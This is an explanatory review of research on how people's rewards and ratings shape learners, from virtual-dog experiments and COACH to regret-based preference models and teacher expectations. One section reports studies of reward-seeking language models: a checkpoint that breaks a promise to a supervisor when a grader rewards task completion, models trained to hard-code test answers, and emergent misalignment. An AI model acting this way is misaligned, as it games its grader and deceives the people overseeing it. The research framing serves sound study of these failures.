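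These judgements allowed the researchers to look for cycles without assuming how much praise makes up for a scolding. A loop between two path tiles counted as a positive reward cycle if the person rewarded both steps. A longer loop through the flowerbeds counted if the person had said that a dog would accept that sequence of feedback or a less generous one. The feedback of 36 of the 39 people contained at least one positive cycle. Because a net gain does not always mislead a learner, the researchers also calculated what a reward-maximising learner would do with each person's feedback. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have gone round in circles for 38 of the 39.

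The longest loop examined goes up the path, right, down through the flowerbeds and back to the start. Participants' feedback for it added up to +1.20 on average, so the rewards for the correct steps outweighed the penalties for walking through the flowerbeds.

Praise is a natural way to communicate, while a biscuit looks more like a payment, so the labels on the slider might have affected the result. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people, giving half a scale of physical consequences (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half a scale with only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people produced cycles, compared with 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

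People did not all use the same strategy, however. Fifteen of the original 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, much as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the task, so they had probably not misunderstood it. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or marking which tiles were allowed. An action-signalling learner would get conflicting evidence from them, because they rewarded opposite moves from the same tile. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that people teach by incentives than for the claim that they all label individual actions as right or wrong. Ho, Littman and colleagues, who first reported the data in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), found only one participant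 whose feedback followed a reward-maximising pattern.

The second experiment addressed the objection that sensible trainers reward small steps early on and withdraw the rewards later. In it, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of what they did, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the long loop on day eight. Rewards for the correct steps shrank over time but did not disappear. Feedback for the final loop still averaged +0.67, and was positive from 24 of the 37 people.

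Another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days. Rewards for the intermediate steps kept falling but were still clearly positive when the dog walked the loop. Feedback for the whole loop averaged +0.19, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. This weakens the case against the incentive theory, because people eventually removed most of the net reward from that loop. The dog did not try the other loops, such as walking back and forth on the path, which may still have given a positive net reward. Simple action-signalling doesn't predict shrinking rewards either, since a correct step is equally correct every day. Rewards may shrink because people adjust feedback to the learner's current skill, as the section on expectation discusses.

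The dogs in the second experiment never exploited their rewards during training, so participants had little reason to change their approach. In the third experiment, the learners responded to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each and assigned each participant to one of six learning algorithms. Four maximised reward, either by trial and error or by planning with a map of the grid. The other two inferred the target policy. One started by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, and the other considered only policies that would be best if each tile had a fixed reward.

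Participants trained their learner for ten days, with at most ten steps a day. The learner was a dog in two of the studies and a four-year-old boy in the third, who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. Some learners maximised reward, and others inferred the target policy. People generally taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they taught the whole task much more often to the learners that inferred the policy. Reward-maximising learners tended to walk back and forth collecting praise without ever finishing the task.

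Algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to be harder to train. In all three studies, people had less overall success with algorithms that planned ahead than with those that relied on trial and error. The trial-and-error algorithms sometimes reached the house only because they had failed to find the loop that earned more reward.

The participants rewarded the reward-maximising learners about as much for the intermediate steps as they rewarded the others, so they did not solve the problem by cutting the rewards that the learner was exploiting. In the first study, they gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead.

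The task itself was not too hard for these algorithms. In simulations, all six eventually learned it from a trainer that punished backward steps and trespassing and rewarded only entry to the house. So feedback designed as an incentive can work for both kinds of learner, but people did not give it without prompting. Ho and colleagues did not test whether people would change their feedback if they were told how the algorithm used it.

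The setting was also very simple, with nine tiles and one correct route, so there was little doubt about what "correct" meant. Participants knew that the dogs and the child were not real. None of the studies presented the learner as a robot or an AI system, and people may train machines differently. The results show that a literal reading of feedback can fail even when raters judge each action accurately, but they do not show how often this happens in larger tasks.

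### Punishment as a message

The two theories also make different predictions about punishment. If punishment works only as an incentive, it has to impose a loss on the offender, whereas a symbolic punishment might be enough if it works as a message. In four experiments described in *Punishment*, Sarin and colleagues found that people expected a symbolic punishment, which sent a message without imposing a loss, to be as effective as one that imposed a loss. In some situations people consistently preferred the symbolic one. They also readily looked for the message behind a punishment, and expected an offender to learn more when the message was easier to infer.

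These results concern people's expectations, so they do not show that symbolic punishments change behaviour as much as costly ones. They suggest that raters may attach meaning to a signal that has no cost. A machine that reads feedback literally would ignore such a signal. So would the Bayesian learner above if its designers recorded the punishment as f = 0, because it treats 0 as uninformative. Designers would need to record what a signal means separately from how much it costs.

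What a reward or punishment means is not completely independent of how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Ho and colleagues point out that if these signs were arbitrary, a shock could just as easily mean "correct" and a biscuit "wrong". Nobody would naturally use them that way. A biscuit probably works as a sign of approval partly because dogs like biscuits.

### Language models that follow their grader

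A chatbot that receives one score for a whole answer can't go back and repeat a step to collect more reward, so it behaves the same way whether the score is a reward to maximise or a comment that the answer is correct. Cycles could become a problem again for AI agents that earn scores for intermediate steps. Even when only single answers are scored, the model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it expects to score well.

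*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its output, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. High scores alone are not evidence of this, because a model can learn habits that score well without representing a grader. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

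When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between the grader's preferences and the developers'. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, while in the other's, these preferences were reversed.

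Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simple formula for the result:

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the opposite) − (rate of f when these preferences are reversed)

Here f is a feature of behaviour, such as using single rather than double quotation marks in code. If a model used single quotes in 80% of programs under the first set of documents and 30% under the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials without one, models that learned what one party preferred often inferred that the others wanted the same. Following the grader could then have been an attempt to please the user.

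One test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its programming task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished, the rate was 9%. For an early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points over the run. The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty.

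The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports. In neutral choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints also followed the grader over users or leaders more often, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some longer ones.

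One check of the method used models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour on one feature of coding style, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately judged that Kimi learned the cheating less thoroughly, so the smaller increase is some evidence that the method measures a real difference.

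The late checkpoint resembles the reward-maximising Fido more than the action-signalling learner. Unlike Fido, though, it had documents describing what the developers wanted as well as what the grader rewarded, and it often followed the grader anyway. Better inference about people's intentions would not fix this unless training also led the model to act on those intentions, because a model can use what it infers to earn approval without adopting the intended goal.

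The grader in these experiments was an automated program, so the results do not show that models trained on human ratings learn to please their raters in the same way. All the evidence for growth over training comes from a single run without safety training, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Anthropic has reported related signs in its own models. An automated monitor detected internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it.

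### Changing the meaning of the same act

If a model generalises from what a training example seems to mean, developers might change what it learns without changing the example's answer. *Inoculation prompting* does this by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the answer becomes an example of following instructions. The developers remove the instruction when they use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025).

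In a toy example, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. They also trained GPT-4.1 on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" added to the prompts, which accounted for the Spanish but not the capitals. This model later answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals.

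The method also reduced a more serious side effect called *emergent misalignment*. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this hostility, while the model still learned to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model otherwise picks up signs of malice in the data and shifts its general character to match. An instruction that already calls for malice makes the data less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

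The content of the instruction matters, since a similar prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the errors in it, did not prevent the misalignment. The explanation also fits an earlier finding that insecure code causes less misalignment when the user asks for it for educational purposes. But it does not explain why a later prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though that prompt did not appear in training and contained no malicious request.

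Wichers and colleagues tested whether models could still learn useful skills from flawed examples. In one experiment, they trained a small model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. A careless grader would give such a solution full marks, but it would fail on almost any other input. Trained with ordinary prompts, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, it cheated less and produced more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat.

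Another experiment, closer to a problem with human approval, trained a model on examples in which a user proposed a solution to a maths problem and an assistant praised it before working through the steps. The user was always right in these examples, but the model learned to agree with users who were wrong as well. Most instructions that told the model the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, because the prompt then explained the agreement and the model was less likely to learn it as a general rule. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce false agreement. Small changes of wording also mattered, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

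These experiments challenge the literal reading's assumption that reinforcing an act has a fixed effect on later behaviour. Training on the same act had different effects depending on the accompanying instruction. This suggests another use for information about what human raters meant. If raters approved of flattering answers because they enjoyed the flattery, developers could keep the approvals and add a request for flattery to the training prompts, instead of correcting each score.

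That application goes beyond the evidence, because both groups trained models to imitate example answers and did not use human ratings as rewards. Developers also need to know about an unwanted behaviour before they can describe it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when prompted to. Højmark and colleagues think the method can partly reduce reward-seeking by bringing what developers ask for closer to what the grader rewards, but they warn that models can still generalise in undesirable ways.

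The added instruction, or something like it, may become a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to contain. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow such triggers by adding the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted trait. It pairs the clean examples with a mix of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and requests for the opposite behaviour, so the model is also trained on good behaviour under many different prompts.

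## Expectation: feedback measured against what the rater thinks the learner will do

A swimming coach may applaud when a beginner finishes one length of the pool but say nothing when a club swimmer does the same, because the applause depends on what the coach expected as well as on the swimming. The people who trained virtual dogs may also have been judging them against expectations when they gave smaller rewards to dogs that had improved.

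A rater's expectations can affect a signal in two ways. The rater may compare an action with what the learner usually does now (a *baseline*). A rater who sees only part of a task may also judge that part by what they expect to happen next (a *forecast*). The coach relies on a forecast when they like a slow first length because the swimmer is saving energy for the last one.

### The same step, rewarded and punished

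MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether the baseline changes people's feedback when the action stays the same. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of its behavior. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

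The dog then walked to the goal three times, and participants rated every step on a slider that the researchers scored from −50 to 50. On the first two walks, the dog behaved as its label suggested. On the third, every dog took the alright route, so all participants saw the same first step. They rated that step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good.

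Tired trainers might give less feedback over time, but tiredness does not explain why one group rewarded a step that the others punished. But ratings varied widely within each group, and only the bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two.

The result for the alright dog is also hard to explain with a simple baseline. This dog did exactly what it usually did, so comparing it with its usual behaviour should give a rating near 0, yet people punished it. They may have expected it to have improved by the third walk, or compared its route with the short one they were trying to teach.

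### Advantage

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the learner would do on average under its current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of these values over the actions in that state, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

Suppose a robot can choose between three actions worth 0, 6 and 10. The table shows the advantage of each action for four robots that differ only in how they choose.

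| What the robot does now | V | Advantage of the worst action (0) | Advantage of the middle action (6) | Advantage of the best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the worst | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Picks each equally often | 5.3 | −5.3 | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| Always picks the middle | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Always picks the best | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A trainer gives the middle action +6 if the robot always picks the worst action, and −4 if it always picks the best.

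MacGlashan and colleagues argue that advantage captures several useful habits of animal trainers. Trainers give larger rewards for larger improvements. They may reward an intermediate behaviour at first and punish it later, once the animal can do better. They also reduce praise as the animal learns. If a robot that always picked the worst action starts to pick the best one half the time, V rises to 5 and the advantage of the best action falls from 10 to 5. Once the robot always picks the best action, that action's advantage is 0 and the trainer can stop giving feedback.

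Exact advantage feedback would also prevent lasting positive reward cycles. In every state, the advantages average 0 over the learner's own choices, so a dog that always walked the same loop would earn no reward for it. The people who trained the virtual dogs didn't give exact advantage feedback, since they still clearly rewarded steps the dog had mastered. Advantage therefore seems to predict whether feedback rises or falls better than it predicts the feedback's exact size.

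### COACH: a person in place of the critic

MacGlashan and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In an ordinary *actor-critic* program, the actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward to expect and, after each action, calculates how much better or worse the result was. This difference is a noisy estimate of the action's advantage. If human feedback is already an estimate of advantage, a person can replace the critic.

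After receiving feedback f for action a in state s, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ (theta), by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses this action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets the size of the change. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from gaining an advantage just because the robot tries them more often. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

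If the feedback equals the advantage on average and the learning rates are suitable, this rule converges to a policy that no small change would improve. It also converges this way if the trainer uses a different baseline, as long as it is the same for every action in a given state. If a trainer adds 2 to every rating, each action the robot tries gets an extra push upwards, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the extra pushes cancel out on average. So the trainer who punished the alright dog for failing to improve would not necessarily mislead COACH.

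Training a real robot also requires accounting for the delay in human feedback. People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, but the robot in this study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the program assigned each signal to the action six steps earlier. It also kept a fading record of recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*, so that one reward could strengthen a whole sequence.

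*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with an eligibility trace converges under advantage feedback. The proof uses the fact that later advantages average 0 and so give earlier actions no systematic credit. A generous trainer is more of a problem with a trace, because it can credit actions simply for leading to states where the trainer is kinder.

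### How a robot can unlearn what it has just been praised for

Tapering praise causes problems for a learner that assumes a fixed standard. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each signal as an example of an action's fixed reward. TAMER learns to predict these rewards and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

The trainer wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which the program added together, and then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it moved forward.

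Suppose the robot had learned to predict a reward of 8 for staying and 3 for moving. A reward of 1 for staying would then lower the first prediction, and if it fell below 3, the robot would move. The trainer meant "still right", but the algorithm treated the small reward as a correction. COACH avoids this problem because any positive signal makes staying more likely.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, including following the ball and going back and forth between the two objects, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used the habits that COACH supports, so these trials are weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to larger neural networks, which learned from raw images in the game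 Minecraft.

Policy-dependent feedback is harder to store and reuse. A rating of +6 for the middle action is right for a robot that usually does worse, but it would mislead one that has learned to do better. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change rewards during training, recommends treating such feedback as advantage because it is mathematically different from a fixed reward. Designers who keep old ratings would need to record which version of the learner received each one.

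### Judging an unfinished task by where it is heading

When raters compare short clips of behaviour, they often have to judge a task before it is finished. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches its charging dock. Two clips begin with the robot three steps from the dock. It takes two steps towards the dock in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Most people would prefer the first clip, although the robot loses 2 points in both.

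Most methods for learning from such comparisons use the *partial return*, which is the total reward within the clip. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, two partial returns of −2 give each clip a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to *regret* instead, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

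regret = V\*(start) − (reward during the clip + V\*(end))

V\* is the total reward that the best policy could still collect. It is −3 at the start of either clip. The robot that approaches the dock ends one step away, so its regret is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. The other ends five steps away, so its regret is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. The formula therefore gives the first clip about a 98% chance of being preferred.

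Regret is the sum of the advantages of each action in a clip, with the sign reversed and the best possible policy as the baseline instead of the learner's current one. A perfect learner therefore has a regret of 0, and no learner can exceed expectations.

The difference between partial return and regret is clearer when chance is involved. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was usually a bad decision. The full version of regret removes the effect of luck and measures only the quality of the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect people can judge either way, depending on how the researcher asks.

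### Testing regret on people's choices

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and smaller costs and bonuses depended on the road. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

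Regret predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The improvement was modest, and much of what people chose remained unexplained. But among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's prospects more, so they were clearly considering more than the reward collected so far.

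The choice of model also affects what a machine can learn. Suppose the robot in the earlier example gained 1 point for each step instead of losing 1. The two clips would still have equal partial returns, as would any other pair with the same number of steps. A learner that assumes partial return therefore can't tell from such choices whether the robot should hurry to the dock or wander forever. Knox and colleagues prove, however, that a learner using the regret model can work out which policies are best if it has unlimited choices made according to regret, because the clips with zero regret show the right actions in every state.

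With small sets of human choices, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model, while both models did so with the largest sets. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without them, it produced a policy worse than choosing at random.

Developers who assume partial return may still get good results by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when choices follow regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm learns an estimate of each action's advantage relative to the best policy and treats it as a reward. If the estimate is exact, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so maximising the total still leads to the best behaviour.

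But estimates usually contain errors, and even small errors can give a loop a positive total, creating another positive reward cycle. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. The learner is then not maximising a total, so it gains nothing by looping. They tested this with simulated choices that followed regret exactly, which real people's choices do not.

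They also apply the argument to RLHF for chatbots, which usually treats each answer as a complete episode even when the conversation continues. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer may be good because it helps the user later. It makes more sense if the score is an advantage, which already takes later turns into account. That interpretation requires raters to consider the rest of the conversation when they compare answers, and the mathematics can't establish whether they do.

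### Whose future does the rater imagine?

To judge by regret, raters need to know the best possible way to continue, which is hard in a difficult task. *SP3O* (2026) makes a less demanding assumption, that raters watch the clip, form an idea of how this learner behaves, and imagine it continuing in the same way. If a robot approaches the dock but keeps turning back at the last moment, a rater who imagines the best continuation will see it as one step from success, while a rater who extrapolates from what it has done so far will expect it to turn back again.

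The rater's forecast may also be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as judging a clip by the reward in it plus their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of the final state's value. For example, a rater may prefer a robot that takes a long detour because they wrongly believe the bridge on the direct route is closed. A learner that takes the choice literally may conclude that the rater likes the detour. Collecting the same comparison from more people who share the mistake would strengthen that conclusion, but a clip of the robot crossing the bridge could correct it.

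### Asking raters to use a particular standard

Designers can also try to change how people judge, so that the algorithm's assumptions are more accurate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

In the first experiment, people saw either the partial return or the regret of each route displayed beside it. About 40 people saw each version, and their choices moved significantly towards the number shown, although nobody had told them to use it. This only tests the principle, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward and would not need to ask people about it.

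The other methods are more practical. The researchers taught some participants to calculate one of the measures and apply it to new pairs of routes. This worked for both measures. They then trained another group in the delivery game and tested them in a different game with a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained participants also already followed regret fairly closely in the new game, which left less room for improvement.

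The easiest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in choices towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved choices slightly towards regret, but the difference could have been chance. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up moved them towards judging its decisions instead.

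Only 9 or 10 people took part in each condition of the training and question experiments, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Following the algorithm's assumption more closely also didn't always help it learn. People who learned to use partial return used it reliably, but their choices produced poor reward functions, probably because partial return omits information the algorithm needs. Still, the results suggest that raters who see the same behaviour may answer different questions about it, and that a designer who asks only which clip is "better" lets each rater choose the question.

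### What pupils infer from praise and blame

People who receive feedback also try to infer the expectation behind it. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues began studying a case where praise can make a pupil look less able. Two pupils pass an easy test, and the teacher praises only the first. Both then fail a difficult test, and the teacher blames only the second. Many observers conclude that the teacher thinks the second pupil is more able.

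Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, describe several explanations. According to one, observers reason about effort. A teacher who blames a pupil for failing must think that the pupil could have succeeded by trying harder. The psychologist Manfred Hofer found the same effect when observers knew that both pupils had tried equally hard, and proposed a simpler explanation:

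feedback = result − expected result

Suppose two pupils each score 60, and the teacher expected 50 from one and 80 from the other. If the feedback is the score minus the expectation, the first pupil gets +10 and the second gets −20. The formula for advantage uses the same subtraction, but here the baseline is the teacher's belief about the pupil. Observers who know the score can work out the expectation from the feedback, since 60 − 10 = 50 and 60 + 20 = 80.

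People do not always reason this way. Kaspar and Stelz gave a written version of the story to 141 people aged 11 to 96. About 43% thought that the teacher considered the blamed pupil more able, and 47% thought the teacher considered that pupil less able. Those who explained the teacher's behaviour by ability usually gave the first answer, while those who thought the teacher liked one pupil more tended to give the second. Earlier studies had found the effect in 64% of people on average, and children under nine did not show it. If adults who know the test result and the difficulty of the task disagree about what praise implies, a machine that receives only the praise is unlikely to be able to infer it.

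### Stating the standard along with the criticism

A teacher can remove some of this uncertainty by stating the standard. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 44 American seventh-graders, half Black and half White, who had written essays about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, wrote critical comments on the drafts. The researchers then attached one of two handwritten notes to each essay at random, without telling the teachers which pupils received which. One note gave the teacher's reason for the comments: "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." The other said only that the comments were feedback for the pupil.

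Among Black pupils, 7 of the 11 who received the high-expectations note revised their essays (64%), compared with 3 of the 11 who received the neutral note (27%). After adjustment for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft, the estimates were 71% and 17%. White pupils also revised more often after the high-expectations note (82% against 64%), but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the effects on Black and White pupils was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that the note helped one group more than the other.

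A second experiment with 44 new pupils measured the quality of the revisions. Black pupils who received the high-expectations note scored 11.9 out of 15 after adjustment, compared with 9.5 for those who received the neutral note. Independent markers, who did not know which note each pupil got, also scored the first group higher. In both experiments, the high-expectations note most helped Black pupils who had previously reported little trust in their school. UT Austin College of Liberal Arts describes a follow-up that found fewer discipline incidents the next year and higher college enrolment more than five years later.

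Yeager and colleagues think the note worked because it ruled out bias or a low opinion of the pupil as the reason for the criticism. They warn that pupils may take heavy praise for mediocre work as a sign of low expectations. Earlier laboratory studies had found that neither high standards nor reassurance was enough alone. The note gives pupils both a standard for the current draft and a forecast that they will reach it.

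An ordinary learning algorithm could use the information such a note gives about the standard, even though it has no suspicions for the note to remove. A rating of 4 out of 10 from someone comparing an essay with published work means something different from a 4 from someone comparing it with other first drafts. A designer can ask raters which comparison they are making.

### Do expectations change what pupils achieve?

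Expectations might also change the learner. In a 1968 study, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make unusual progress. They had chosen these pupils at random, but reported that the pupils later gained more on an IQ test than their classmates did.

Researchers have disputed the size of this effect ever since. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), Rosenthal soon tried to repeat the result at another school and found no benefit. The same paper reports that only slightly more than a third of all replications were statistically significant. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, a review of 35 years of research, concludes that the effects are real but typically small, and more likely to fade than to accumulate. Powerful effects may still occur among pupils from stigmatised groups, which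 would fit the results of the note experiments.

Publication bias probably inflates these results too, especially those of small studies, as the psychologist Lee Jussim argues in *Teacher Expectations*. Studies without random assignment may also fail to show whether pupils did well because their teachers expected it, or teachers expected it because they knew their pupils. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* describes how hard it has been to show that the expectations themselves make a difference.

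For a machine interpreting feedback, the accuracy of expectations matters more than their power. The review of 35 years of research found that teachers' expectations are mostly accurate. If the same is true of people who train machines, the baseline in a rater's mind will usually be close to the learner's real level, as COACH assumes. But teachers know their pupils for months, while a paid annotator may see only one answer from a model and have to guess what it can normally do.

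### Can a learner recover the standard from the signals?

A single rating does not show what the rater expected. If feedback is quality minus expectation, a rating of +2 could mean a quality of 6 against an expectation of 4, or 9 against 7. Observers of Meyer's two pupils could work out the expectation because they already knew the test result, but a machine usually needs the rating to find out how good its behaviour was. If its ratings fall over time, it cannot tell from the ratings alone whether its behaviour has become worse or its rater has become stricter.

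The learner often doesn't need to know the rater's standard, because an expectation that applies equally to two actions cancels out when the two are compared, just as a rater's general generosity does. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses this to deal with raters whose standards shift during training. It draws on recorded ratings from 50 people who each watched programs learn three video games, including a treasure hunt and hide and seek. A rater might at first reward a program for exploring, then later punish the same exploring because they expect it to have found the treasure by then.

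Their method compares only behaviour that the same person rated within a five-second window, because it assumes a rater's standards barely change in that time. Each window contains 10 ratings, which give 45 pairs. The higher-rated behaviour in each pair counts as preferred, but ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. The method then trains a reward model on these comparisons. This worked better than learning directly from the ratings when the feedback was of high quality. Combining the reward models of many raters worked in more cases, and in the harder games it outperformed rewards written by experts.

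These results support making comparisons over short periods, but they are weaker evidence that standards drift. Ji and Chen's main evidence is that the same person gave similar behaviour very different ratings. Careless or tired raters would produce that pattern too. Designers could test for drift more directly by showing raters the same clip early and late in training. Since the clip is unchanged, a steady shift in its rating in one direction would probably mean that the standard has moved.

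*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) builds changing standards into the rating scale. Early in training, when most behaviour is poor, the scale has several grades of poor. As the learner improves, these merge into a single low grade, and new grades appear at the top. This lets raters make useful distinctions at each stage, but the designers have to decide in advance how the standard will change.

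Comparisons deal with forecasts less well. Two clips may end in different places, so the rater may imagine a different future for each, and subtracting one rating from the other leaves the difference between those futures in the result. The most direct solution is to show the whole task. If both clips start in the same place and run until the task is over, the rater has no future left to imagine. Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return then predict the same choices, provided actions have predictable results. But raters would have to watch much longer clips, and a single choice between two long clips gives little information about which of the many actions made one better.

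## Guidance: signals about what to do next

Evaluation and expectation both concern what the learner has already done, but people teaching a machine often also want to tell it what to do next. If they can only give scores, many will use the scores for this.

### Rewarding an empty bowl

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) used it to study how untrained people use a reward signal. The robot stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. The robot can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. It has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such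 as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1.

Eighteen people each trained a robot named Sophie to bake a cake, for as long as they thought necessary. At any moment they could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object as they did so, the reward was "about" that object. The learning algorithm did not use this information, but the researchers recorded it to find out what people were trying to communicate. The instructions said that players could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send feedback messages. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could bake alone at the end. All but one succeeded.

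A player who follows the instructions should attach a reward to the object the robot has just used. Eight players did this with fewer than half of their object rewards. Some of the other rewards could have been late or careless clicks, so the researchers looked for a case with only one sensible interpretation. They chose rewards given to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf and the robot was facing it. Leaving an empty bowl or tray on the shelf doesn't help to bake a cake, so the reward can't be praise for what the robot has done with the object. It makes sense only as a suggestion to pick the object up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards.

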